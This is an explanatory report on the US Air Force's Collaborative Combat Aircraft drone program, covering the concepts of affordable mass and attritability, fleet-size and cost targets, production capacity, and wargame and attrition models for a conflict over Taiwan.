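# Affordable mass and attritability in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program

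## What is affordable mass, and how does it differ from attritability?

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force is buying to fly missions with its crewed fighters. A pilot in a nearby fighter gives the semi-autonomous jet a task, and its software handles the flying without step-by-step commands. General Atomics, an established drone maker, builds the FQ-42A, and Anduril, a younger, venture-backed firm, builds the FQ-44A. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). Three months later, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink named the two aircraft Vengeance and Fury (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*). By early December, an FQ-42 prototype had launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches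 AIM-120 from internal bay*).

A CCA's first job is air-to-air combat, and its other jobs include jamming and reconnaissance. At a 2022 press session, Brig. Gen. Joseph Kunkel said that in thirty years as a fighter pilot he had often wished for more missiles (U.S. Air Force, *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, 2022). He said a CCA gives the pilot an extra weapons bay and more sensors.

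The Air Force calls the reasoning behind the program "affordable mass", meaning large numbers of combat aircraft at a unit price it can afford. An older term, "attritable", describes an aircraft built for reuse but cheap enough that losing some in combat is acceptable. The two ideas share an origin, and for years officials hardly distinguished between them.

### A smaller, older and costlier fighter fleet

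The Air Force had 4,729 active fighters in 1968 and about 3,939 in 1991, as the Cold War ended. The count then fell to 2,431 in 2003 and 2,091 in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). In May 2026 Meink told Congress that the service had 1,098, against a legal minimum of 1,145. That count includes only aircraft assigned to combat units, so comparing it with the 2013 figure overstates the decline. The average fighter is now 27.4 years old. Across the whole Air Force fleet, average age rose from 17.2 years in 1994 to 31.7 in 2024, while the share of aircraft available to fly fell from 72.9% to 53.9%. The Congressional Budget Office expects the number of fighters to keep falling until 2030 and then recover.

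Price is a large part of the reason. In 1979 Norman Augustine, a Defense Department official, compared the unit costs of successive US fighters and found that they had risen about tenfold every twenty years since 1910. If a fighter costs c₀ in some starting year, then one that appears t years later costs roughly

c(t) = c₀ × 10^(t/20)

which works out at 12% a year, or a doubling every six years. Augustine drew the joke conclusion that in 2054 the entire defense budget would buy one aircraft, which the services would have to share.

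The trend is called Augustine's law, and *Updating Augustine’s Law*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, extended it to 2024. The F-35 cost $140 million on average when it entered service in 2016, excluding research and upkeep. The estimate for the Next Generation Air Dominance program's crewed fighter, since named the F-47, was $300 million. The Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighters in fiscal year 2025, 72% fewer than in 1985.

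Augustine's law fits these latest figures only loosely. Ten years after 2016, with the F-47 still in development, the formula already gives about $440 million, well above the estimate. Augustine's prices also include ordinary inflation, though CSIS says removing it changes little. But even if the price only doubles from one generation to the next, the fleet will shrink unless the budget doubles too.

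Complexity alone may not explain why fighters have become so expensive. A 2009 study by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, found that cars and integrated circuits had improved enormously with almost no growth in cost. CSIS points to mergers among defense contractors, contracts that reimburse a company's costs, and the way the Pentagon writes requirements. If CSIS is right, removing the pilot will not by itself make the CCA cheap.

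Planners have in mind a war with China over Taiwan. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* opens with a 2021 warning from Gen. Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, that the existing fighter fleet would not succeed in plausible versions of that war. China would fight close to home, while US aircraft would depend on a few large bases within range of Chinese missiles. The Mitchell Institute (2020), an airpower think tank, expected salvos against those bases to destroy more aircraft than air combat would. CSIS notes that replacements would come slowly, because a new F-35 arrives two to three years after the order and the supply chain is sized for about 150 a year. Maj. Gen. Scott Jobe, who handled plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, summed up the problem at the 2022 briefing as how to get more aircraft into an air campaign at a reasonable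 price.

### From the Valkyrie to Skyborg

In 2014 Dave Walker, the Air Force's deputy assistant secretary for science, technology and engineering, was worried about how much combat aircraft cost and how long they took to arrive. He told the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) to "go build something," which led to the Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft Technology program. Lewis (2026) tells the program's history in the AFRL video *Low Cost Attritable Aircraft Technology Program*.

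The program's engineers set a cost target and then got as much performance as they could within it. In a 2020 talk quoted by CSIS, Doug Meador, the program's deputy manager, explained that weight is one of the best predictors of an aircraft's cost, so under the usual cost models the only way to make an aircraft cheaper is to make it lighter. Meador's team used commercial manufacturing processes to lower the price per pound.

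Kratos, a maker of target drones, won the contract for a demonstrator. According to the defense news site The War Zone, the goals were a price of $3 million or less each for up to 99 aircraft and $2 million or less each for orders of 100 or more. The aircraft had to carry 500 pounds to a point 1,500 nautical miles away and return, dash at nine-tenths of the speed of sound, hold two small bombs internally, and operate without a runway. The Air Force paid about $7 million of the contract's $40.8 million, and Kratos paid the rest. The demonstrator, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, first flew on March 5, 2019, two and a half years after the award. A rocket can launch it, and it lands by parachute.

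Lewis credits the Valkyrie with proving that a high-performance uncrewed aircraft is possible for under $3 million. The Mitchell Institute estimated that a Valkyrie with minimal mission systems costs $2–3 million, that a full set of sensors and avionics could raise the price of an aircraft of this class to $10–15 million, and that the most capable might cost $20 million or more. Critics still judge the CCA against the $3 million target, but that target never included the cost of fully equipping a combat aircraft.

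Skyborg, which began in 2019, supplied the software, an artificial pilot that the government owned and could install in different companies' airframes. By the 2022 briefing it had flown on four of them, and Brig. Gen. Dale White, who ran the Air Force's fighter and advanced aircraft programs, said that the CCA would build directly on it. The plans of that period still assumed short-lived aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine described machines that would never have a major overhaul or a service life extension. White wanted the bare vehicle to cost single-digit millions and warned that payloads would push the total much higher. He also said that the more capable such systems become, the less expendable they are in combat.

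Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief in those years, had the most radical version. He thought the military needed "things we could lose" fighting alongside its best aircraft (The Cipher Brief, *AI, the Future of the DOD and Elon Musk*). His Digital Century Series, which covered both crewed and uncrewed designs, would have completely changed how the service bought aircraft. In an interview with Tirpak (2019, *Q&A*), Roper sketched a contract for 50 aircraft, two options for 25 more, and a competition for the next design after four or five years. The Air Force would retire each type as its successor arrived, early enough to avoid the major overhauls that old aircraft need, and use the savings on upkeep to pay companies for design work. CSIS's *The Air Force Digital Century Series* observed that for this to work, the Air Force would have to retire aircraft quickly and on schedule.

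Frank Kendall, who became Air Force secretary in 2021, respected Roper but thought the service had to be careful about where it applied such ideas. The Replicator initiative also adopted the idea of machines that are losable by design. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the initiative in August 2023, with the goal of fielding thousands of attritable drones of many kinds within two years.

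### Three meanings of attritable

Military writers place aircraft on a scale from expendable to exquisite. An expendable aircraft, like a cruise missile, flies once and is certain to be lost. An exquisite aircraft is highly capable, expensive and expected to return from every flight. Attritable aircraft fall in between. In *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a survey for a Pentagon information center, Milonas, Knight and Hundman (2024) stress that attritable aircraft differ from expendable ones because nobody intends to lose them, though a commander may accept a higher rate of loss. House lawmakers later tried to set a price ceiling for each of the three categories.

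It is hard to decide which aircraft belong in the middle. One test is price. Milonas and colleagues trace the first use of "attritable" in official program documents to a 1999 Pentagon test report on the Predator drone. The report described the Predator as attritable because the air vehicle cost less than $3.5 million and its loss over enemy territory would not give away sensitive technology. Later definitions often drop the second condition. The usual price range now is $2–20 million. Milonas and colleagues credit this range to the Air Force, but the chart they reproduce comes from *Understanding the Promise of Skyborg and Low-Cost Attritable UAVs*, a Mitchell Institute briefing by Gunzinger and Autenried (2021). A tenfold range is too wide to define the category well, and writers do not keep to it. Milonas and colleagues count a small Skydio reconnaissance drone as attritable at about $39,800,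 one-fiftieth of the lower limit.

Another test is how many sorties the aircraft should last. Gunzinger and Autenried give a range of tens to 100, over a few years at most. This boundary is also blurry, since Milonas and colleagues list a design offered by the British company BAE Systems as attritable but able to fly more than 100 missions. They also found that the Pentagon had set no general service life or reliability standard for the category.

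Under the third meaning, an aircraft is attritable if a commander is willing to lose it for the sake of the mission. The Air Force Research Laboratory's definition leans toward this meaning but also draws on the other two. The laboratory's *XQ-58A Valkyrie* describes a reusable aircraft priced low enough that the service can afford to lose it in combat.

The same aircraft can pass one of these tests and fail another. A hypothetical drone that costs $15 million and lasts fifteen years of regular flying would pass the price test but fail the sortie test. Whether it passes the third test would depend on the mission, because a commander might risk it to protect a bomber but not on a routine patrol.

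### The change of March 2023

On March 8, 2023, at an Air & Space Forces Association conference in Colorado, Jobe told a panel that the number of CCAs planned "doesn't mean though that this is an attritable type of platform"; the number was about affordable mass. Kendall had just mentioned a planning figure of 1,000 aircraft, which many listeners took to mean that the aircraft would be disposable. The War Zone's *‘Affordable Mass’ Concept Driving Air Force’s New Advanced Drone Initiative* (2023) treated Jobe's remark as confirmation of a shift already visible in 2021.

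Jobe argued that the Air Force would reuse these aircraft, and that the mission commander or the officer in charge of the air campaign should decide in combat whether a particular target justified risking one. An engineer designing the aircraft years earlier could not know those circumstances. White, on the same panel, added that designing for early loss would limit the commander's choices. A durable aircraft can still be sent on a one-way mission if the stakes are high enough, but one that wears out after a few flights cannot be kept for later use.

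Steve Fendley, who ran the drone division at Kratos, had made the engineering case to the same outlet two years before: "I can't design an airplane to be good for five flights, right?" He was objecting to the idea that a designer can aim for a precise and very small number of flights. Expected life does affect cost on a coarse scale, since an engine that must run for decades costs more than one that need only last months, as CSIS point out. According to Fendley, a designer can instead start from a target cost and then trade performance against it. If one more dollar buys 20% more of some kind of performance, the designer should spend it, and if giving up 2% of performance cuts the price of a component by 20%, the designer should accept the loss.

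Jobe was rejecting less than the headlines implied. Leaving the choice to the commander is the third meaning of attritable. The Air Force had given up the second meaning, a short life fixed in advance, and with it Roper's plan to retire aircraft quickly. The decision about risk is also not entirely the commander's, because it depends largely on the aircraft's price and the number in reserve, which designers and budget officials set long before the war. White conceded this in the earlier remark about capable systems being less expendable, and Jobe acknowledged on the panel that choices about weapons and sensors belong to the design stage.

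In practice, the change affects upkeep. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Command Planner*, the service had earlier planned to fly its drones until they wore out, then retire them or use them in one-way attacks, so it would not need an extensive maintenance system. Jobe now spoke of a service life of "5, 10, 15 years", though this was not yet settled. Some aircraft would fly regularly so that pilots could learn to work with them, while others would stay in storage until a war. A fleet kept that long needs hangars, spare parts and mechanics, which add to its life-cycle cost even if the purchase price stays low.

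Affordable mass describes a fleet and the budget that buys it, while attritability describes a single aircraft or the attitude to losing it. A service can have affordable mass without much attritability if it buys many aircraft at a tolerable price but still hates to lose them. White told the panel that affordability is worth only as much as the capability that comes with it.

Official language in 2025 and 2026 seems to have followed Jobe. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, an Air Force report sent to Congress in October 2025 describes CCAs as augmenting crewed fighters and increasing capacity at lower cost, which is affordable mass in other words. The AFRL video of January 2026 uses "attritable" only in the name of a past program, and by 2024 the Air Force was calling even that line of research "affordable". "Attritable" is still used for other drones. In August 2025,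 *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2025), from the Pentagon-sponsored center, still presented it as a current category. Outside government, *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper, applies the word to systems priced orders of magnitude below today's military platforms, a class far cheaper than any CCA. The confusion Jobe complained of has persisted, and in July 2026 an essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) still objected that defense planners use "attritable" as shorthand for cheap and expendable.

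## Where do the figures of 1,000 aircraft and one-third of an F-35 come from?

Frank Kendall made the figure of 1,000 CCAs public on March 7, 2023, the day before Jobe's panel. Rosenberg, in *Aiming high*, an article for the defense publisher Janes, quotes the speech. Kendall assumed two CCAs for each of 200 new crewed fighters, the future F-47s, and two for each of 300 F-35s:

(2 × 200) + (2 × 300) = 1,000

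Kendall told the audience that this was a planning assumption, not an inventory objective, according to *200 NGAD Fighters, 1,000 Advanced Drones In USAF's Future Plans* (TWZ, formerly The War Zone, 2023). Planners needed a number to work out what bases, training ranges and upkeep the drones would require. At a press session afterwards, Kendall called the figures "somewhat arbitrary" and a reasonable first batch. Janes reported that he did not know what the final fleet or ratio would be and wanted to start with at least two drones per fighter.

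Later in 2023 Kendall said he had also published the number to show companies that the Air Force was serious, so that they would invest in the technology and in efficient production. TWZ's *CCA Loyal Wingmen Drones To Cost Quarter To Third Of An F-35* also quotes him as expecting the fleet to be "very likely" larger than 1,000. Kendall had reached that figure by doubling a count of fighters, not by estimating how many drones a war with China would take. It also includes no reserve for drones that are under repair or lost.

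### What has happened to the inputs

The number of drones per fighter has the larger effect on the total, and it has gone up. *AFA 2024* (Rosenberg, 2024) reports that Kendall told reporters in September 2024 that he had started with a range of three to five CCAs per crewed aircraft and that the service was now discussing bigger numbers. For the same 500 fighters, three drones each would total 1,500 and five each would total 2,500. A fleet of 1,000 drones would be enough to give only 200 fighters five each.

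The figure of 200 crewed fighters was less firm than the speech suggested. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force had never stated an official purchase objective for the aircraft when the fiscal 2025 budget documents came out. TWZ noted that 200 is roughly the size of the F-22 fleet, which the new fighter is meant to replace. An error in this figure would matter less than an error in the number of drones per fighter. Fifty fewer F-47s would remove 100 drones from Kendall's total, while one more drone per fighter would add 500.

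The mix of fighters has also changed. The Air Force plans to pair the first CCAs with F-22s and F-35As, and only later with the F-47, according to Defense-Aerospace's *The USAF’s 10-year fighter plan defines a 1,558 low-risk fleet*. Kendall had not counted the F-22s, but there are about as many of them as the F-47s in his sum, so substituting them leaves the total roughly the same. Bombers add nothing to the total. Kendall said in 2023 that a drone with enough range and payload to accompany the B-21 had not looked very cost-effective.

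The target of about 1,000 aircraft stayed the same throughout. In July 2024, the Air Force planned to field at least 1,000 by the late 2030s, according to *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen* (Albon, 2024). The service's June 2026 announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, still gives an intended fleet of approximately 1,000 but no longer includes a date.

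### The price goal

In March 2023, Kendall wanted a CCA to cost "a fraction" of an F-35, and later that year he narrowed this to a quarter or a third. Shephard Media's *Focus on economy over capability highlights the cost imperative for CCA success* quotes his goal as about $25 million per airframe, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* puts it at around $30 million or less. Both figures are far above the $3 million once set for the Valkyrie.

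The dollar value of a share of an F-35 depends on which of the aircraft's several prices is used. In 2023, TWZ put the Air Force's version at $69.9 million without its engine, and the average across all three versions at about $82.5 million with engines. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill adds $704 million for five more of the Air Force's F-35As, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. That is $140.8 million each, though the sum may cover more than the aircraft themselves.

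| F-35 price used | Price | A quarter | A third |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A without engine, January 2023 | $69.9 million | $17.5 million | $23.3 million |
| Average of all versions with engine, 2023 | $82.5 million | $20.6 million | $27.5 million |
| Illustrative range | $80–110 million | $20–27.5 million | $27–37 million |
| Five extra F-35As, Senate draft for 2027 | $140.8 million | $35.2 million | $46.9 million |

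A $30 million CCA meets the one-third goal only if an F-35 costs at least $90 million. In the talk where he set the goal, Kendall put the F-35 in the "100 million dollar plus category", which makes a third at least $33 million. The goal also becomes easier to meet whenever the F-35's price rises, even if the CCA gets no cheaper. *Massed Modular Aircraft* (July 2026), a request for proposals from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for a different drone, used "exquisite" for aircraft costing more than $30 million. A CCA priced at a third of $110 million, or about $37 million, would fall into that class.

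By September 2026 officials were using a lower number, $20 million. It came up when Lt. Gen. Christopher Niemi, the Air Force's chief modernization officer, compared the CCA with the planned successor to the MQ-9 Reaper drone. The $20 million is a rough goal for a bare airframe, without the expensive sensors and systems (Defense One, 2026). The Air Force also has separate contracts for the software that flies the mission, and pays a license fee for it. An F-35's price includes its radar and other sensors, so comparing it with the $20 million figure makes the CCA look cheaper than it is. The cost of the missing equipment is not public.

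### From 100 aircraft to 500

In April 2024 Kendall told Congress that the Air Force expected to have more than 100 CCAs ordered or delivered under Increment 1 by 2029, and that it might eventually buy 1,000 to 2,000. With his original figure of 500 fighters, that would be two to four drones per fighter.

Two years later the Air Force reopened these figures. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* reports that White, by then a four-star general overseeing the program, told a conference on March 17, 2026, that the service's planners were asking what the right number was. One option was to build more of Increment 1 than planned, partly because production might otherwise lapse before Increment 2 was ready. White expected an answer in the summer or fall.

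The near-term target rose before then. *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (Army Recognition, 2026) reports that budget testimony to Congress on April 29 put the target at more than 150 aircraft before fiscal year 2031, which begins in October 2030. The June contract announcement repeated the number, with "the end of the decade" as the deadline. *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that on September 14 Meink told the Air & Space Forces Association's fall conference that the Air Force intended to have at least 500 in service by 2032. The higher target seems to answer White's question in favor of building more of the current designs, although Meink did not say how many of the 500 would come from Increment 1.

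These targets count different things. Kendall's 100 included aircraft that the Air Force had ordered but not yet received. Meink spoke in June of "procuring" 150, while Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter and advanced aircraft programs, spoke of delivering them. The 500 are aircraft in service, which is the most demanding measure, so the increase since 2024 is somewhat larger than it appears from the numbers alone.

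Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft* (2026) reported another figure from the same day, a goal of 1,000 new autonomous aircraft by 2032. That total combines 500 CCAs with 500 Massed Modular Aircraft (MMA), the drone meant to succeed the Reaper, so it is different from Kendall's figure. For the CCA alone, 1,000 remains a long-term aim. The MMA is a separate program with a price goal of about $10 million, which, as TWZ notes, again excludes sensors.

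### Contracts and money

On June 17, 2026, General Atomics and Anduril each received a contract for final development and production. The contracts cover the first three lots, or yearly batches, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*. Neither the contracts' value nor the size of any lot is public. Helfrich said only that the commitment to deliver at least 150 aircraft sets a minimum for the total. Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which lost in 2024, were allowed to compete again but were not selected. The two winners will have equal opportunity to receive orders, and the Air Force will not reopen Increment 1 to other companies. According to Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, Anduril says its contract also lets the Air Force buy more lots over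 the next several years.

For fiscal 2027 the Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy CCAs, its first purchase money for the program. It also requested $150 million in advance purchases for 2028 and $1.37 billion for research and development, after spending almost $1.91 billion on development since 2024. The budget documents do not give the number of aircraft. The $996.5 million would buy about 50 at $20 million each, 40 at $25 million, or 33 at $30 million. The true number is probably lower because the money also pays for initial spare parts. Other accounts pay for operation and upkeep, the rest of the life-cycle cost.

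Congress had not approved the 2027 budget by mid-November. In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that cut some Air Force programs and increased funding for others (Stassis, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five draft bills on November 16, six weeks into the fiscal year. Helfrich said that the Air Force would order the first lot once the 2027 budget was approved, so the delay affects the schedule.

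### Can the factories and the budget reach 500?

If the Air Force has 150 CCAs at the end of 2030 and wants 500 by the end of 2032, it must take delivery of 350 in two years, or 175 a year. The manufacturers' stated capacity is higher, at up to 222 a year. Anduril's Arsenal-1 plant can deliver up to 150 aircraft a year in its current configuration, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Pentagon Awards Production Contracts for New Unmanned Aircraft*. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Highlights CCA Leadership at Farnborough* puts the capacity of the company's main plant at six a month, or 72 a year.

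Those are the makers' figures for what their lines could produce, and neither company has yet built CCAs at near that pace. Defense One (2025) reported that in March 2025 General Atomics was making about three and a half aircraft of all kinds a month, down from a peak of eight and a half in 2019, and was waiting for more funding before it finished its CCA lines. In October 2026 the company brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to raise FQ-42 output, according to *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* (Trevithick, 2026).

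Money looks like the tighter limit. At $25 million each, 175 aircraft a year would cost about $4.4 billion, which is more than four times the 2027 request for CCA purchases and about a seventh of the $30.64 billion that the Air Force requested for all aircraft purchases that year. Even at $20 million each, the total would be $3.5 billion a year. Because companies need orders well before they deliver, much of the increase would have to appear in budgets before 2032. Meink's target is plausible as industrial planning, but it depends on several years of appropriations that Congress has not yet considered.

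### The claim to be beating the price goal

Officials have repeatedly said the program is doing better than Kendall's goal. White said in March 2026 that program leaders had set a cost limit early on and stayed "well within that". Helfrich said a week later that the Air Force was beating the goal, and in June he repeated that a CCA costs less than a third of an F-35. The actual costs are classified for now, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026).

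There is some reason to believe the officials. Helfrich said the Air Force chose the two companies partly for their ability to meet demanding cost criteria, and it made them compete against three larger rivals. The $20 million airframe goal also leaves room for several million dollars of equipment before the total reaches a third of even the 2023 average F-35 price. But White and Helfrich were describing a program they run, and "less than a third of an F-35" could mean a price below $23 million or a price of $45 million, depending on which F-35 price is used and what the CCA price includes.

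Outsiders can check the budget request, the published F-35 prices and, over time, how many CCAs reach units, but not yet what the Air Force pays for each one. If the Air Force published the number of aircraft in the first lot, dividing the purchase budget by that number would give a rough average cost, including spare parts. It may choose not to. It already withholds the number of B-21 bombers it buys each year, although the B-21's budget is public.

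## What would combat losses do to the fleet?

A rough way to compare a cheap aircraft with an expensive one is to work out how much hardware the Air Force loses, on average, each time it sends one out:

hardware cost per sortie = unit cost × loss rate

If a $27 million aircraft fails to return from 3% of its sorties, losses cost an average of $0.81 million per sortie. For a $3 million aircraft that fails to return from 20%, they cost $0.6 million. If the more expensive aircraft's loss rate stays at 3%, the cheaper one costs less per sortie until its own loss rate reaches 27%. These inputs are illustrative, because no CCA has fought yet and its loss rate is unknown.

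The comparison holds only if both aircraft can do the mission. If the cheaper one carries half as many missiles, the Air Force has to send two, and the cost rises to $1.2 million. The formula also leaves out fuel, weapons and ground crews, which cost more when a mission takes more sorties.

Losses also compound. If a fleet starts with N₀ aircraft and has a loss rate of q, then after n sorties each it is down to about

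N = N₀ × (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fleet of 500 aircraft flew 20 sorties each with a 3% loss rate per sortie, about 272 would be left. Replacing the other 228 would cost about $6.2 billion at $27 million each. It would take about 18 months at 150 aircraft a year, the rate Anduril says its plant can reach.

| Loss rate | Left of 500 after 20 sorties each | Left of 500 after 60 sorties each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 409 | 274 |
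| 3% | 272 | 80 |
| 4% | 221 | 43 |
| 8% | 94 | 3 |
| 20% | 6 | 0 |

In the first example, the fleet with the 3% loss rate flies about 7,600 sorties. The Air Force would lose about 1,520 of the $3 million aircraft flying that many. They would cost only $4.6 billion, but building them at 150 a year would take ten years. The cheap aircraft is a bargain only if factories can make it much faster or the Air Force has bought a large stock before the war.

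Assuming a constant loss rate is a simplification. The rate would probably be highest in the first days, while the enemy's air defenses were intact, and commanders would hold aircraft back as their numbers fell.

### A month of fighting over Taiwan

*No Dominant Strategy for Air Dominance* (Sharp, 2025) applies this kind of arithmetic to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in the early to mid-2030s. The study, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), assumes that the US has 500 CCAs available in the region, two-thirds of an estimated 750 worldwide. Under the Air Force's current target, the entire fleet could number 500 in 2032.

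Losses depend on how often each aircraft flies, so Sharp first modeled that:

sorties per day = 24 ÷ (transit + loiter + turnaround + maintenance time, in hours)

Transit time is the round-trip distance flown at 500 knots. Turnaround, which includes refueling and software updates, takes two hours. Maintenance takes one hour at a US main base or two hours elsewhere, plus 0.68 hours for each flight hour. A CCA that flies 750 nautical miles from a smaller base and comes straight back therefore needs about 3 hours for transit, 2 for turnaround and 4 for maintenance. That 9-hour cycle allows 2.7 sorties a day. Sharp also lowered the sortie rate of bases close to Taiwan, assuming that Chinese attacks would disrupt work there. In the main example, the fleet averages about two sorties a day per aircraft.

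That example has the CCAs fire their missiles and return at once. With two missiles per sortie, 500 aircraft could launch more than 2,000 missiles on the first day. If they stayed near Taiwan to search or jam for as long as their fuel lasted, they could launch fewer than 1,500. Returning at once takes more fuel, up to 4.1 million pounds a day (nearly 100 C-130 transport loads), compared with 2.9 million (about 70 loads). But an aircraft that lingers near the enemy needs better stealth and sensors, and Sharp expected this could push its price far above the Air Force's goal.

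Sharp selected 25 airfields in Japan and the Philippines and tested 15 ways of spreading the fleet among them. Concentrating the aircraft at fewer bases produced more sorties but would also give China fewer places to hit. A limit of 36 aircraft per base, which requires 14 bases, looked like a good compromise. It yielded 85–90% more sorties near Taiwan than a limit of 24, while higher limits added progressively less. Four airfields about 800 nautical miles from Taiwan, three in Japan and one in the Philippines, were useful in every version with 36 aircraft per base. Otherwise the best bases depended on the mission, which is why the paper's title refers to the lack of a dominant strategy.

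Sharp then used two loss rates from the US Eighth Air Force's bombers over Europe, 8% for early 1943 and 4% for early 1944. At 8%, the whole CCA fleet is lost in 23 days. At 4%, 41 aircraft remain after 30 days, close to the 43 the simple formula gives for 60 sorties.

How quickly a fleet shrinks depends heavily on how often it flies. A CCA fleet that flies two missions a day and loses 4% of its aircraft on each one shrinks by almost 8% a day. Heavy bombers in 1943 did not fly that often.

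The same problem affects a rule of thumb from Mike Benitez of Shield AI, which makes autonomous flight software. At Jobe's 2023 panel, he said that an air campaign can sustain losses of about 1%, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's transcript, *Advancements in Collaborative Combat Aircraft CONOPs* (2023). At two sorties a day, even a 1% loss per sortie would shrink the fleet by 45% in a month. Benitez's larger point was about replacement. He said the Eighth Air Force absorbed losses of 10% a month for two years because American factories were making 1,000 bombers a month. A line making 150 CCAs a year delivers about 12 a month.

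In a short war, then, most replacements would have to be built before the fighting starts. Sharp calculated that keeping at least 200 CCAs in action for 30 days would take nearly 800 in reserve, on top of the original 500. That is consistent with the higher loss rate, at which the first 500 fall to 200 in five or six days. Keeping 200 aircraft flying twice a day then takes 32 replacements daily. At 4%, a similar calculation gives a reserve of only about 300, so the need for a reserve is more certain than its size.

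If 1,300 CCAs were in the Pacific and again made up two-thirds of the worldwide fleet, that fleet would total almost 2,000, twice the Air Force's long-term goal. Sharp still judged that goal a reasonable starting point.

The alternative to a reserve is to buy fewer, more survivable aircraft. Sharp priced the 1,300 CCAs at $10 million each, or $13 billion in all. The same money would buy 500 aircraft at $26 million each. For 200 of those to survive 60 sorties without a reserve, their loss rate would have to be about 1.5% per sortie. The choice depends mainly on whether an extra $16 million per aircraft can cut the loss rate from 8% to 1.5%, which cannot be determined from the model.

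The $10 million price came from industry experts, but officials now quote $20 million for the bare airframe. At that price, the 1,300 aircraft would cost $26 billion. The CCAs now in production are therefore toward the expensive end of Sharp's tradeoff, and they need a low loss rate to justify their price.

Sharp warned leaders not to base decisions on this model alone. It leaves out exchanges of fire with Chinese forces, crewed fighters and aerial refueling. In the model, attacks on bases reduce sorties but do not destroy aircraft. The loss rates come from 1940s bombers, so they show how sensitive the fleet is to losses but do not predict CCA losses.

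### Which drones would planners risk first?

*The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes a wargame that the Mitchell Institute held in July 2023. Three teams of Air Force and industry experts planned air operations for the first two weeks of a war over Taiwan in 2030, and a team of China specialists played the opponent. The US teams could use existing fighters, Reaper drones and ten CCA concepts from an earlier workshop. CCAs costing $2–15 million counted as expendable, those costing $15–40 million as attritable, and those costing more than $40 million as too valuable to risk.

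All three teams expected severe losses for any aircraft that flew into intact Chinese air defenses, so they sent large numbers of CCAs in first. One team had to clear the way for strikes by attacking Chinese fighters and radar planes. It opened with 110 expendable drones about the size of long-range cruise missiles, each with two air-to-air missiles and no landing gear, along with 30 larger unarmed drones. Bombers, fighters and ground launchers launched the 110 smaller drones, which the team did not expect to get back. Some acted as decoys to make the defenders switch on their radars and waste missiles. Others hunted the radar planes. At the game's prices, the 110 would cost between $220 million and $1.65 billion.

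The team's second wave had 12 crewed fighters and 24 reusable CCAs, the same two-to-one ratio as Kendall's planning figure. Each of these drones carried six missiles, as many as an F-22, and flew ahead of the fighters to draw fire.

Another team used drones to provoke Chinese aircraft into taking off, then timed its main attack for when the Chinese planes would be low on fuel. The China team planned massive strikes on the bases those drones flew from. The US players responded with camouflage, decoys and frequent moves, and accepted that this would take more people and supplies than operating from a few large bases.

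As their campaigns went on, the teams shifted from expendable drones to reusable ones. They concluded that the Air Force needs a mix of both, and that drones carrying air-to-air missiles must be able to survive at least until they reach their launch point. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War*, participants said the drones had made China use up large numbers of missiles. The participants also all agreed that CCAs would not reduce the number of modern crewed fighters the Air Force needs.

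At their target price, the FQ-42A and FQ-44A belong in the middle group, so they resemble the second-wave drones. The game gives much less support for using them in the first wave, because the planners had cheaper aircraft for many of the jobs where they expected the heaviest losses.

Gunzinger and colleagues based their findings on the teams' choices, which are useful evidence of how experienced planners would use CCAs but do not measure how many would survive. The Mitchell Institute also has an interest in the outcome. It belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the Air Force, and one stated aim of the report was to inform Congress of the need to buy CCAs quickly. The report recommends raising the Air Force's budget by 3–5% a year for a decade or more. Executives from two drone makers, Kratos and General Atomics, spoke at the launch event, according to the institute.

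Jobe went further at the 2023 panel, saying that the Air Force's internal analysis, done partly with the Navy, showed overwhelmingly that affordable mass changes "our loss exchange ratios dramatically in our favor." A loss-exchange ratio is the number of enemy aircraft destroyed for each aircraft lost. Jobe gave no figures. He cited campaign analysis and wargames again a year later, in the discussion published as the Mitchell Institute's *CCAs as a Disruptive Force* (2024). The Air Force has not released the analysis, so outsiders cannot check the scenarios, the assumed loss rates or what counted as a loss.

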